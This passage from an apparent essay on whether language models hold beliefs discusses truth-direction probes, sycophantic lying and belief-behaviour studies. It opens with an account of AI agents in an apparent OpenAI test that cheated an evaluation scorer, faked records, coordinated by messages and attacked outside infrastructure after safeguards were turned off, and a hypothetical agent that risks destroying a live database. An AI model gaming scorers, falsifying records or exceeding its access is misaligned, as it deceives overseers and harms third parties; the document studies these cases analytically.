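The public argument was mostly about a more dramatic description of the hack, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told as an epic about three successive AI "civilizations", according to Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*. In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, Olson (2026) objected that such language distracts from OpenAI's failures, and that words like "wanting" can lead people to assume sentience without noticing.

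*To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of 'Radical Intentionalists'* (Salvaggio, 2026) makes the political version of this objection. If policymakers explain an incident only by what the AI intended, they hold the machine responsible and overlook the company that designed it. Salvaggio's longer essay on the OpenAI incident, *Models Don't Go Rogue* (Cybernetic Forests), lists what people decided: OpenAI turned off the safeguards, set impossible tasks, left a route to the internet and didn't watch what happened. The essay adds that the phrase "1,200 agents" suggests many independent minds, when it was mostly one model running many times.

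OpenAI's own findings support much of this. The company found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating, and that cheating had become more common as training went on. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. In a later test, running a model with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. An alert on 27 June had led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such warnings.

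These facts explain why the agents were able to attack anyone, and they point to the most useful remedies. They don't explain why agents that already had correct flags kept working. Salvaggio might not object to explaining that with a belief. He often finds it useful to ask what a model is trying to do, so long as people also ask what its designers were trying to make it do. He objects to treating the model's intentions as the only explanation worth having.

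A specific attribution can even lead back to the people responsible. Saying that "the agents believed the scorer would check their records" raises the question of why OpenAI gave them unsolvable tasks and left them to guess at the scoring, whereas "the AI went rogue" ends the inquiry. Some legal scholars also separate intention from blame. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes that the law treat some AI conduct as intentional but attribute it to the humans on whose behalf the system acts. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) defines intentionality as a pattern of behaviour that depends on how developers build a system, so finding it in a product is evidence about the developer's choices. Salvaggio's worry still applies to headlines, because few of their readers will see the qualifications.

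### Keeping the prediction and dropping the word

A sceptic can accept Millière's prediction and still refuse to say the agents had beliefs. They could say that the agents were working from text that described a strict scorer, and that different text would have ended the attack. This explanation uses no psychological words, and nothing in Shanahan's paper counts against it.

The sceptic's explanation is hard to generalize. The agents got their idea of the scorer from a research paper and from one another's messages. They might have lost it by reading the scorer's code, by getting a notice from OpenAI, or by hearing from an agent that had passed with a calculated flag. The idea also had many effects, from avoiding flags to faking records. A sceptic who lists each text and effect separately can't predict what a new message would do. The sceptic could instead group the texts by what they imply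 about the scorer, but that would describe something with content, which combines with a goal to guide action. An interpretationist means only this by "belief", and a sceptic who dislikes the word can say "quasi-belief".

The word "believed" may still lead people to infer that the agents were conscious, that they deserve blame, or that they would expect the same kind of scorer in every other test. The prediction supports none of these inferences. By Shanahan's requirement, there is also a stronger case that the agents had a belief about the flags than that they had one about the scorer. They could check their method of calculating flags against the world, and one of them did, by extracting a real flag and finding that it matched. They also tried to gather evidence about the scorer, but learned very little.

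An experiment could show how much the sceptic's description leaves out. Researchers could give GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model behind the other 5 per cent of the agents, the same impossible tasks in a properly sealed environment, with the calculated flags within reach. They could tell some agents in their instructions that the scorer checks only the flag, show others the scorer's code, and let a third group find a message about this from another agent. If all three groups submit their flags and stop looking for ways to deceive the scorer, we could predict all three results by attributing one belief to the agents, that the scorer checks only the flag. If only the direct instruction works, the sceptic's description in terms of particular texts predicts the results better, and even the narrow claim about what the agents believed would be wrong.

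## Whether models represent truth the same way in every domain

The experiment on the scorer would show only what the agents do, but researchers can also look for beliefs inside a model. Tern should probably represent true claims about capital cities and promises in much the same way if it has a single set of beliefs covering every subject, but it might represent them quite differently if its beliefs about each subject are separate. To find out, researchers train a probe to tell true claims from false ones in one domain, then test it in another.

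### How researchers train and transfer a truth probe

1. The researchers collect claims or answers whose truth they know, usually half true and half false.
2. They run each one through the model and save the activations at one layer, either for the last token or averaged over several tokens. For a model with 8 billion weights, this gives a list *h* of about 4,000 numbers.
3. They fit the probe, which has a weight for each of those numbers. It multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant to get a score.
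4. They calculate the AUROC on held-back cases from the same domain, then apply the same weights, unchanged, to activations from another domain and calculate it there.

For the third step, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, use a standard method called logistic regression. Let *y* be 1 for a true case and −1 for a false one. The method looks for the weights θ and the constant *b* that make this total as small as possible:

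(1/N) Σ log(1 + e^(−y(θ·h + b))) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

The first part is the average penalty over the N training cases. A true case with a score of 3 gets a penalty of about 0.05, and a false case with the same score gets about 3.05. The second part keeps the weights small so that the probe relies less on quirks of the training set. The weights define the probe's direction in activation space.

Early studies disagreed about how far these directions carry over between domains. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes on several subjects and found that they could classify claims about another. Marks and Tegmark (2023) reported a truth direction that held across topics and sentence structures. Altering activations along it could change whether the model treated a statement as true. But Azaria and Mitchell's probes were among those that failed when Levinstein and Herrmann tested them on negated sentences.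 According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), Bürger and colleagues (2024) explained this failure with two directions. One separates true claims from false ones whatever the wording. The other also separates them when the claims are affirmative, but is reversed when they are negated. A probe trained only on affirmative claims cannot tell the two directions apart, so it learns a mixture of them.

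### Seven question-answering tasks

Azizian and colleagues tested probes on the models' own answers instead of ready-made claims. They gave three small models questions from seven datasets: four on general topics, one on biology, one on simple arithmetic and one on harder math word problems. A language model graded each answer against the correct one, and the probe had to predict from the activations at the end of the answer whether the answer was right.

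Probes trained on any one of the general-knowledge sets TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA also worked on the other two, but most other transfers went badly, especially to and from biology and mathematics. The probes' directions followed a similar pattern. In the main model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the cosine between the TriviaQA and NQ directions was above 0.7, while nearly all the other pairs were below 0.5 (1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles). When the researchers limited each probe to a few activations, most pairs of probes shared less than 15 per cent of them.

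The paper's title calls these directions orthogonal, which is a little strong. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, while two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Two probes with a cosine below 0.5 can therefore still have a good deal in common. The cosine also predicted transfer only roughly, accounting for 35 per cent of the variation in how much performance the probes lost.

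Even probes trained on six of the tasks did clearly worse on the seventh than a probe trained directly on it, as did a more elaborate system that could choose among 16 small networks. But when Azizian and colleagues trained one probe on all seven tasks, it did only slightly worse than the probes specialised for each task.

The errors on unfamiliar tasks were serious for anyone hoping to use a probe as a fact-checker. Probes with an ordinary cut-off labelled 34 per cent of wrong answers as correct on average, and at least 69 per cent in the worst fifth of tests. A much more cautious method of setting the cut-off reduced the average to 9 per cent, but the probes then labelled only 24 per cent of right answers as correct.

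### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

The most thorough study so far gives a more encouraging picture. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, propose that a model has truth directions of every degree of generality, from some that work in all domains to some that work in only one. They tested this mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, with claims of five kinds:

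- definitional, such as that a triangle has three sides
- empirical, such as that Paris is the capital of France
- logical, such as that 99 is less than 100
- fictional, such as that Peter Pan can fly
- ethical, such as that it was not wrong to tell a jury the correct information

They also built two tests of lying. For *sycophantic lying*, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a short biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. If the model dropped its first answer for the user's, they counted the new answer as a lie. They paired each lie with a case in which the same user favoured the model's original answer. For *expectation-inverted lying*, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. A user would then expect falsehoods, so they counted true statements as lies.

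| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any of these domains | The same domain | Above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| Any of the five kinds of truth | Either kind of lying | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five kinds of truth | About 0.28 |

The last figure is well below chance because the probe was trained on labels that marked true statements as lies, so it seems to have learned some of the ordinary truth direction in reverse. The 0.55 for expectation-inverted lying is more puzzling. A probe that tracked literal truth in all circumstances should have scored near 0 there, since the labels were reversed, and a probe that tracked honesty as the researchers defined it should have scored near 1. The probes did neither, so a single sentence of instruction was enough to disrupt whatever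 they were tracking.

The probes may have failed on sycophancy for either of two reasons. The model may know that its new answer is false but represent that in a way the probes can't read. Or it may have changed its mind, since a physics professor's opinion is evidence about physics. The model gave way less often when it was confident in its first answer, as someone weighing evidence would. Restricting the test to cases where the model had been confident, or had been right, made little difference to the probes' results, but neither restriction rules out a change of mind.

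*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) offers evidence for the first explanation. In each of 12 other models, Pandey ranked the attention heads by how strongly they responded to the difference between true and false statements, and again by how strongly they responded to whether a user was right or wrong. The median overlap between the top heads on the two lists was 67 per cent. Many of the same heads were also involved when users asked the models to agree with opinions that had no factual answer, but the direction of their signal was nearly at right angles to the one for factual error. A probe can therefore fail to transfer between two tasks even when many of the same heads handle both.

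During post-training, the models' representation of sycophantic lying also moved further from their representation of ordinary truth. Probes trained on every kind of truth except ethics scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of Llama 70B, which had only been through pretraining, and 0.62 in the chat version. In the 8-billion-weight Llama, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.59. Ying and colleagues suggest this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The shift was less clear in Qwen models, where it appeared only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily.

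Finally, they trained a single probe on all the domains together, including both kinds of lying. It worked about as well in each domain as the best individual probe. They conclude that a probe's failure to transfer doesn't show that a general direction is missing, since a probe trained on one domain may not find it.

### A worked example in two dimensions

A probe can miss a general direction, as a hypothetical model with only two activations illustrates. On the first activation, true claims average 2 units higher than false ones in both geography and medicine. On the second, true claims average 4 units higher in geography but the same as false ones in medicine. Each activation varies around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. The first activation carries the general direction, and the second carries one specific to geography.

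The best geography probe weights the two activations in proportion to how well they separate true from false, so it gives them weights of 1 and 2. The probe's signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) measures how well it performs. It is the gap between the average scores of true and false claims, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within each group. If the scores follow bell curves, then AUROC = Φ(SNR/√2), where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) builds on this textbook formula.

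In geography, the geography probe's gap is (1 × 2) + (2 × 4) = 10 and its standard deviation is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24, so the SNR is 4.47 and the AUROC is above 0.99. In medicine, its gap is 2, so the SNR is 0.89 and the AUROC is 0.74. A probe trained on medicine would give the second activation no weight and have an AUROC of 0.92 there. The geography probe contains the general direction, but its weight on the second activation adds noise in medicine.

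Now suppose that the second activation varies much more in medicine, with a standard deviation of 4, perhaps because it responds to how technical the wording is. The geography probe's AUROC in medicine drops to 0.57. But neither probe has changed, so the cosine between them is still 0.45. The ordinary cosine doesn't reflect the drop because it doesn't depend on how the activations vary in the new domain.

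The measure that Ying and colleagues prefer, Mahalanobis cosine similarity, does take account of it. For two probes with weights *a* and *b*, it is

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) × √(bᵀΣb))

where Σ is a table of how much each activation varies in the test data and how the activations vary together. If every activation varied equally and independently, this would be the ordinary cosine. In the example, the similarity between the geography and medicine probes is 0.58 at first and 0.17 once the second activation becomes noisy, so it falls along with the AUROC.

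Across pairs of domains in Llama 70B's real activations, this similarity measure accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in transfer (R² = 0.98), compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. The activations had 8,192 dimensions but varied mostly along fewer than 100, so most of the weights compared by the ordinary cosine hardly mattered. The follow-up paper proves that the relationship between similarity and transfer should be nearly a straight line under certain conditions, such as equal numbers of true and false cases. It also notes that the measure's practical use is limited because calculating it requires a probe trained on the new domain, and therefore labelled cases from that domain.

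### Overlapping directions

Ying and colleagues removed from a model's activations everything that a linear probe could use to detect one kind of truth. Probes for that kind fell to chance, but probes trained on the other kinds still worked perfectly in their own domains, which would not happen if the model stored truth along only one direction. After the removal, however, these other probes transferred to some domains and failed completely on others.

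The researchers also removed directions that worked in all domains, then directions that worked in several, and trained new probes on what was left. Many of these probes did well in their own domain and close to chance elsewhere. The simplest arrangement the team found to explain all the results relied most on directions shared by three to six domains. This evidence suggests that a model's truth directions partly overlap across domains, rather than being the same in all of them or separate in each.

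### Why the two studies seem to disagree

One paper concludes that models have many irreconcilable geometries of truth, and the other concludes that general truth directions exist. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in what the two teams measured.

| | Azizian and colleagues | Ying and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | The model's own answers to questions | Supplied claims for the five kinds of truth and expectation-inverted lying; the model's own answers for sycophantic lying |
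| What the label records | Whether the answer was correct | Whether the claim was true (reversed for inverted lying), or whether the model gave up its first answer |
| Main model | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Joint probe with the target domain left out | Clearly worse than a specialised probe | None reported |
| Joint probe with the target domain included | Slightly worse than a specialised probe | About as good as the best individual probe |

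The two teams got similar results when they ran the same test, training on every domain including the target. The pessimistic conclusion rests mainly on the test that left the target domain out of training, which is the test that matters to someone who wants to read a model's beliefs about a new subject.

The success of joint training is also weaker evidence for a general truth direction than it looks, because a joint probe can succeed when the model has no such direction. Suppose that in the model with two activations, true claims average 4 units higher than false ones only on the first activation in geography, and only on the second in medicine. A geography probe then does no better than chance in medicine, with an AUROC of 0.5. But a joint probe that weights both activations equally has an SNR of 2.83 and an AUROC of 0.98 in each subject, just short of the specialised probes. Ying and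 colleagues allow for this possibility, suggesting that their general directions may be combinations of specific ones.

The labels matter even more when studying what a model believes. If Tern sincerely believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia and said so, a perfect belief probe would output "true", which would be a mistake according to Azizian and colleagues' labels. To predict whether an answer is correct, a probe has to detect something like doubt, and a model's doubt about an unfamiliar name may look nothing like the signs of an arithmetic error. Poor transfer between those tasks is therefore weak evidence about how the model represents its beliefs. Supplied claims about well-known facts are a better test, because the model's beliefs about them should nearly always match the truth.

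Even so, a probe could transfer between the supplied kinds of claim unusually easily. Four of the five kinds came from the same language model and had the same format, as replies to a request for a fact. The empirical claims also covered geography, science and history, so a probe trained on them had already been trained on several subjects.

### One subject, several truth directions

Poulis and colleagues also used supplied claims, but varied how much work it takes to check them. The simplest claims are about which country a city is in. Others add a negation, join two claims or give the number of cities in a list that belong to a country. All of these draw on the same knowledge about cities. A separate group consists of sums with one, two or three operations.

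In Llama 3.1 8B, a truth probe could transfer to a different subject yet do poorly on harder claims within the same subject. A probe trained on one-step sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 at layer 25 on simple claims about cities. But a probe trained on counting over two cities scored only 0.57 on counting over five, where a specialised probe reached 0.82. Poulis and colleagues think the difficulty lies in keeping track of intermediate results, though the harder claims were also longer.

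The results also depend on the layer. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on simple claims about cities was nearly perfect on other such claims but got almost every negated claim backwards. It may have detected whether the city and country went together, regardless of the word "not". By the middle layers, it classified negated claims well. Bürger and colleagues had found their two directions at a layer where both happened to be about equally strong, and that balance was probably a stage in the model's processing.

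Asking the model whether a claim was correct also changed how it represented truth. For simple claims about cities, such as that Paris is in France, the truth directions with and without that question were almost at right angles at some layers, even though the claims were the same. These models had at most 9 billion weights, so larger ones may represent truth more consistently.

### When the fault lies in the probe

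A probe can also fail to transfer because it learned a shortcut. If a model's correct answers tend to be short, a probe can do well by measuring length, then fail on a dataset where length is unrelated to correctness. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026) removed such clues by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to predict whether the added word was right. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so answer length no longer helped.

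Probes trained this way on TriviaQA scored between 0.68 and 0.74 on a second set of general questions and between 0.57 and 0.68 on a third set about less famous people and things. They beat ordinary probes in five of six comparisons. The labels may therefore explain part of the earlier failure, though the two kinds of probe also read different tokens, which could account for some of the difference. All three datasets test factual recall, where Azizian and colleagues had already found good transfer, so the result doesn't show that the method would work for biology or mathematics. In two of the three models, the new probes did little or no better than chance when the researchers left out the added word. Perhaps those models assess an answer this way only when something prompts them to.

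Good transfer can be misleading for a similar reason. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares probe scores with what a classifier could achieve from simple features of the text alone. Garg applied this check to four influential studies, including one on truth. Some of their claims held up, but the text largely explained others.

Some changes do little harm to truth probes. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that, in medical questions, changing the register (how formal or technical the language is) left the truth direction largely intact, although negation and a change of data source both damaged the probes. Results on recent, larger models are better still. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes only on what it calls contextual falsehoods, then tested them on introspective ones. On politically motivated falsehoods,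 the AUROC was at least 0.98 in every model but the smallest. The probes clearly failed only on a model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose, where the AUROC was 0.63.

### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A representationalist also needs to know whether the model uses its truth directions. Ying and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B by steering its activations along one truth direction at a time. On 1,024 factual questions, they measured the odds the model assigned to the correct answer against a wrong answer of the same type. Directions specific to one domain raised those odds by about 5 per cent on average, and the general direction lowered them by about 7 per cent.

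This suggests that a general truth direction can exist without helping the model answer. But the effects are small, and the test was not neutral, because all the questions were factual while the general direction also reflected sycophancy. The direction for sycophancy alone did even more harm. A test that combined factual questions with pressure from users might have favoured the general direction.

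Pandey's results show that a model may use a signal in one setting and not in another. When Pandey silenced the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B, the model's rate of agreement with users' false claims rose from 28 to 81 per cent, but its accuracy at judging facts only went from 69 to 70 per cent. The model had been relying on those heads to resist users' mistakes but apparently didn't need them to judge a claim on its own. Finding out whether a model uses a representation therefore requires testing it in a range of situations, as does finding out whether it has a belief.

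A model's answer can also change in a single case while a truthfulness probe's reading stays almost the same. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces which parts of a network feed the probe and which feed the model's next word. Disabling the parts that fed both cut the probe's score by 93 per cent and changed the output in 67 per cent of cases. Disabling the parts that fed only the output changed the output every time but left the probe's score almost unchanged.

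### Belief and acceptance

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that even if a model uses a truth direction, that direction might not show what the model believes. People sometimes accept a claim without believing it, treating it as true for practical purposes. A lawyer may doubt a client's story but plan the defence around it. Such acceptance guides action, fits reasonably well with other things the person takes to be true and can occur in many subjects, so a representation of it could pass the usual tests for a belief representation.

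Friedman and Duede distinguish beliefs from acceptances by how they change. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptances vary with what is at stake. Training a probe on labelled facts does not require it to separate the two, because the model could safely act on anything it believes in the training data.

Friedman and Duede's argument suggests an experiment with Tern. While Tern is running clean-up commands, engineers could make the consequences of losing data worse without giving Tern any new information about Orders. In a separate test, they could show it a server record proving that Orders is live and leave the consequences unchanged. If the probe's reading for "Orders is a test copy" drops only when the consequences get worse, Tern was accepting the claim for convenience. If it drops only in response to the record, belief is the better description.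 Friedman and Duede say that working out a suitable dataset would be a research task in itself, so their objection is to today's probes and doesn't rule out a better one. The experiment would still require comparing Tern across situations, which is the main thing they ask for.

Friedman and Duede's requirement that beliefs stay the same across contexts is harder to accept as it stands. It would classify every belief that is active in only one setting as an acceptance, including David Lewis's belief about Nassau Street. Friedman and Duede mention fragmentation as another possibility that probes can't easily detect. Responding to evidence is the better test, because a belief with a narrow range can still respond to evidence within that range.

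### What this means for uniformity

So far, real models fall between the extremes of uniformity, as Herrmann and Levinstein expected. Some of the failures above may have occurred because the method read the wrong part of the model. If a method read the right layer for each type of claim and worked across many subjects, Herrmann and Levinstein would count the representation as highly uniform, even though its location varied.

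A model can mark claims as true in the same way across domains even if the claims it marks in one domain conflict with those it marks in another. For example, researchers might find that a probe transfers perfectly from Tern's answers to its clean-up commands, but that Tern represents "Orders is live" as true in the first setting and "Orders is a test copy" as true in the second. Tern's representation of truth would then be uniform even though its beliefs were fragmented. Tern could also use different directions to represent truth in geography and chemistry without holding any conflicting beliefs. How well a probe transfers therefore doesn't show whether a model's beliefs are consistent. Researchers have to test the model's behaviour to find out whether a belief guides its other answers and actions.

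Claims about a probe's reliability, like claims about a model's beliefs, should state the range they cover, including the domains tested, the layer and the kind of prompt. Probes trained on plain facts also worked on Ying and colleagues' ethical claims, which most people agree about. That gives some reason to trust a geography probe on whether Tern thinks it is wrong to lie to a jury, but much less reason to trust it on promises to the dead, where Tern contradicts itself and there are no agreed labels to check the probe against. Researchers could start by testing the probe on promises that nearly everyone judges alike, using both of the wordings that lead Tern to contradict itself.

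## Whether one belief predicts what a model says and does

Even if a probe read Tern's belief about Orders without error, the engineers might still not know whether Tern would make a backup. To find out, they would have to compare what Tern says about a database with what it does to it, across many databases. Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder made this kind of comparison with nine real models in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked whether an observer could sum up some of a model's responses to a case in one number, the model's degree of belief, and use it to predict the model's other responses.

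### Sixteen responses to one case

The cases came from three domains. In the medical cases, a model reads a patient's profile and considers whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the social cases, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and considers whether a particular player is one. In the scientific cases, it reads about a social science experiment and considers which of two conditions produced the higher average result.

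Each domain had 500 cases, and each model gave 16 responses to every case, writing out its reasoning before each one. Three responses were estimates: a probability, a choice among five ranges of probability, and a choice on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. For the other 12, the prompts presented a similar choice in three framings, each at four levels of caution. For example, one prompt might tell the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20 per cent. Another might say that missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one. A third might offer a bet that wins four points if the patient is sick and loses one point otherwise.

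Anyone who only wants the best result on average should respond to these three prompts in the same way. If the probability of disease is p, the bet wins 4p points and loses 1 − p points on average, so it is worth taking when p is above 0.2. Weighing the two screening errors gives the same threshold. A model that takes the bet but refuses to screen therefore either treats bets as a special case or is not acting on a single belief in both cases.

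### One hidden number

Let z be the model's degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the patient has the disease. The observer can't see z, only the responses a₁ to a₁₆. Smolin and Wilder assume that

z ∼ P(η)

aⱼ | z ∼ Fⱼ(z), independently for j = 1, …, 16

P(η) describes how z varies from case to case, and Fⱼ describes how the model turns z into response j. The responses are generated independently given z, so once the observer knows z, one response doesn't help predict another.

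A flexible enough Fⱼ could pack any behaviour at all into one number, so they kept it simple. For a yes-or-no decision, where 1 means acting,

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

Here logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. Because βⱼ is positive, a higher degree of belief always makes the model more likely to act. A large βⱼ means that it switches sharply from not acting to acting. The switch happens where z equals logit⁻¹(−αⱼ/βⱼ), since there the model is equally likely to do either. For the stated probability, they used

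aⱼ | z ∼ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ)

This is a distribution over values between 0 and 1 with mean z, and a larger φ makes it narrower. It puts z on the same scale as the probabilities the model states.

They fitted these equations to about four fifths of the cases, separately for each model and domain. For each remaining case, they inferred z from the three estimates and used it to predict the 13 decisions. Then they inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the estimates.

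### How well the number predicts

The predictions were good in all three domains for the most capable models. The concordance index, which extends AUROC to responses with more than two possible values, was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the responses. Less capable models were much harder to predict. Their chance of acting rose only gradually and noisily with z, while the strongest models nearly always acted once z passed a certain level.

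Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one. A model with one belief for talking and another for acting, as Tern has about Orders, should be easier to describe with two. The second number made no detectable difference, and neither did replacing the straight line in the decision equation with a more flexible curve.

An observer may not need many responses to find z. For the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90 per cent of the above-chance predictive performance of the full set of other responses. If the full set reached a concordance of 0.90, for instance, the stated probability would reach at least 0.86. The stated probability did noticeably worse for weak models, whose z was already less predictive.

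### The rule that carried over

The equations so far need examples of every kind of decision. To test whether predictions could extend to a new kind, Smolin and Wilder used one rule for all three framings:

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)]

The threshold τ is the one that the prompt states or implies, such as 0.2 for the bet that wins four points.

Suppose a model's degree of belief that a patient has kidney disease is 0.15, with α = 0 and β = 4. If the prompt implies a threshold of 20 per cent, logit(0.15) is −1.73 and logit(0.20) is −1.39, a difference of about −0.35. Multiplying by 4 gives −1.4, which corresponds to a 0.20 chance of acting. With the same belief and a threshold of 10 per cent, the difference is 0.46 and the chance of acting is 0.86. The table gives the chance of acting at all four thresholds in the study, both for this model and for one with the same belief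 but β = 1.

| Threshold in the prompt | Chance of acting, β = 4 | Chance of acting, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 5% | 0.99 | 0.77 |

Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β from two framings and predicted decisions in the third. They repeated the test across domains, estimating from two and predicting the third, and then tested a new framing and a new domain together. For the most capable models, the AUROC stayed close to 1, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. For weaker models, the predictions were much less accurate than those made with examples from the same setting.

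The rule linking belief to action, in the form of α and β, carried over from one domain to another, but the beliefs themselves did not. The researchers inferred a separate z for every patient, player and experiment, always from the model's other responses to the same case. Someone who had learned from Werewolf how a strong model acts on its suspicions could predict how it would act on a suspicion of kidney disease, but would still have to find out which patients it suspected of having the disease. This gives some support to a fairly general claim, that these models act on their degrees of belief in much the same way across three very different subjects.

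The fitted rules also help explain apparent contradictions. Suppose a model says that an event has a 60 per cent chance and then turns down a bet that wins two points or loses one, which is worth taking at anything above 33 per cent. The model may still be acting on its stated belief, since the weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent threshold. If a model reliably refuses such bets until its belief reaches 70 per cent, its belief predicts what it does, even though it treats bets oddly. These differences had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds were plotted.

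All of this concerns single yes-or-no decisions with the relevant facts in the prompt, whereas an agent has to find facts and keep using them over many steps. In Okcu and colleagues' maze, the model often revised its choice of move while reasoning, but changes in the correctness of its stated beliefs explained only a small fraction of those revisions. Editing the text of its reasoning strongly redirected its preferred moves, while editing an internal representation that predicted how decisive the model was had much less effect. Over a long task, the text an agent has just written may therefore predict its next step better than its answer to a separate question about the same facts.

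### One case, several lines of reasoning

A sceptic could object that a patient's age and medical history might push all 16 responses up or down together without the model forming a belief. Smolin and Wilder ran a branching test that is relevant to this objection, though they designed it to find out whether beliefs belong to the model or to the instance.

They took 30 cases from each domain and had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case five separate times without being asked for a number. They then asked for a probability five times from the end of each piece of reasoning, which gave 750 answers per model and domain. Typically, about half the variation in answers to the same case was between pieces of reasoning rather than within them. For example, one piece of reasoning might lead to estimates around 0.2 and another to estimates around 0.6 for the same model and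 patient. If the reasoning made no difference, answers that followed the same piece would vary as much as answers that followed different pieces.

In a second version, they sampled 20 pieces of reasoning per case and collected all 16 responses after each. Responses that followed the same piece of reasoning generally predicted one another better than responses that followed different pieces did, sometimes by a wide margin. The patient's profile was identical in both comparisons, so it can't explain the difference. The conclusions reached in the reasoning must explain part of it. Responses that followed different pieces still predicted one another better than chance, so the instances also shared something through their common weights or the facts of the case.

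The belief could therefore be attributed to either the model or the instance. "DeepSeek V3.2 thinks this player is probably the werewolf" can be a fair summary of many runs but a poor prediction of the next one. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports a similar split. When models were asked for probabilities in separate conversations, their answers often broke basic rules, such as that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 1. Within one dialogue, stronger models mostly followed the rules. That is weaker evidence of a settled belief than it may seem, since a model that can see its earlier answers can make the next one fit.

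### Bets on the wrong side

Other studies have found a much looser connection between what models say and what they do. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They measured each model's confidence in up to three ways: asking the model how confident it was, reading the probabilities it gave to possible answers, and sampling many answers and checking how often they agreed. They then gave the models tasks in separate interactions.

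In one experiment, the models bet on future events at odds taken from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model bet at most 79 per cent of the time on the side its own confidence favoured, and the GPT models often bet on the other side in a majority of cases. In another, the models answered trivia questions and could call a reliable search tool. They tended to search more when they were less confident, but the connection was only moderate, and in some cases close to zero. In a third, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. GPT-4o tended to defend the answers it was confident in and give up the others, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did this no more consistently than much smaller models.

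The betting result is the most striking, but the models may have been acting on their beliefs and misunderstanding the market. Suppose a model gives an event a 60 per cent chance and the market price implies 80. The favourable bet is against the event, because a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens costs 80 cents but is worth only 60 by the model's estimate. A model that misunderstood this might bet on the event because it expects it to happen. Pal and colleagues first checked that the models could bet sensibly on a coin toss, and nearly all of them could, but the check couldn't catch this mistake because neither side of a fair coin is more likely. The mistake would also fit their finding that the models mostly bet on the same side whether the prompt told them to maximise their money or the logarithm of it. Learning the market's odds might also have changed a model's estimate,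 but moving towards those odds would only make its bet smaller, not switch it to the other side.

Some of the disagreement with Smolin and Wilder comes from method. Pal and colleagues compared each action with the best one for a model of that confidence, while Smolin and Wilder fitted a curve that could account for a steady bias, such as a dislike of bets. Pal and colleagues also tested an older generation of models, and the weaker models in the later study were hard to predict too. That can't fully explain the disagreement, since Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes did worse than small open models. Pal and colleagues think their ways of measuring confidence may be partly at fault, and that a model may also have no fixed confidence that guides everything it does. Confidence measured by sampling matched behaviour best and confidence measured by asking for a number matched it worst, although the two matched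 how often the model was right about equally well. The comparison is rough, because the researchers did not use every method with every model.

A mismatch can also come from the model's goal rather than its belief. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models could often state their uncertainty accurately, but kept answering as though mistakes hardly mattered, even under severe penalties. Correcting such a model's confidence wouldn't help, because its confidence is already accurate. The paper suggests training that penalises insensitivity to risk, or software that enforces the right decision threshold.

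### Knowing more than they say

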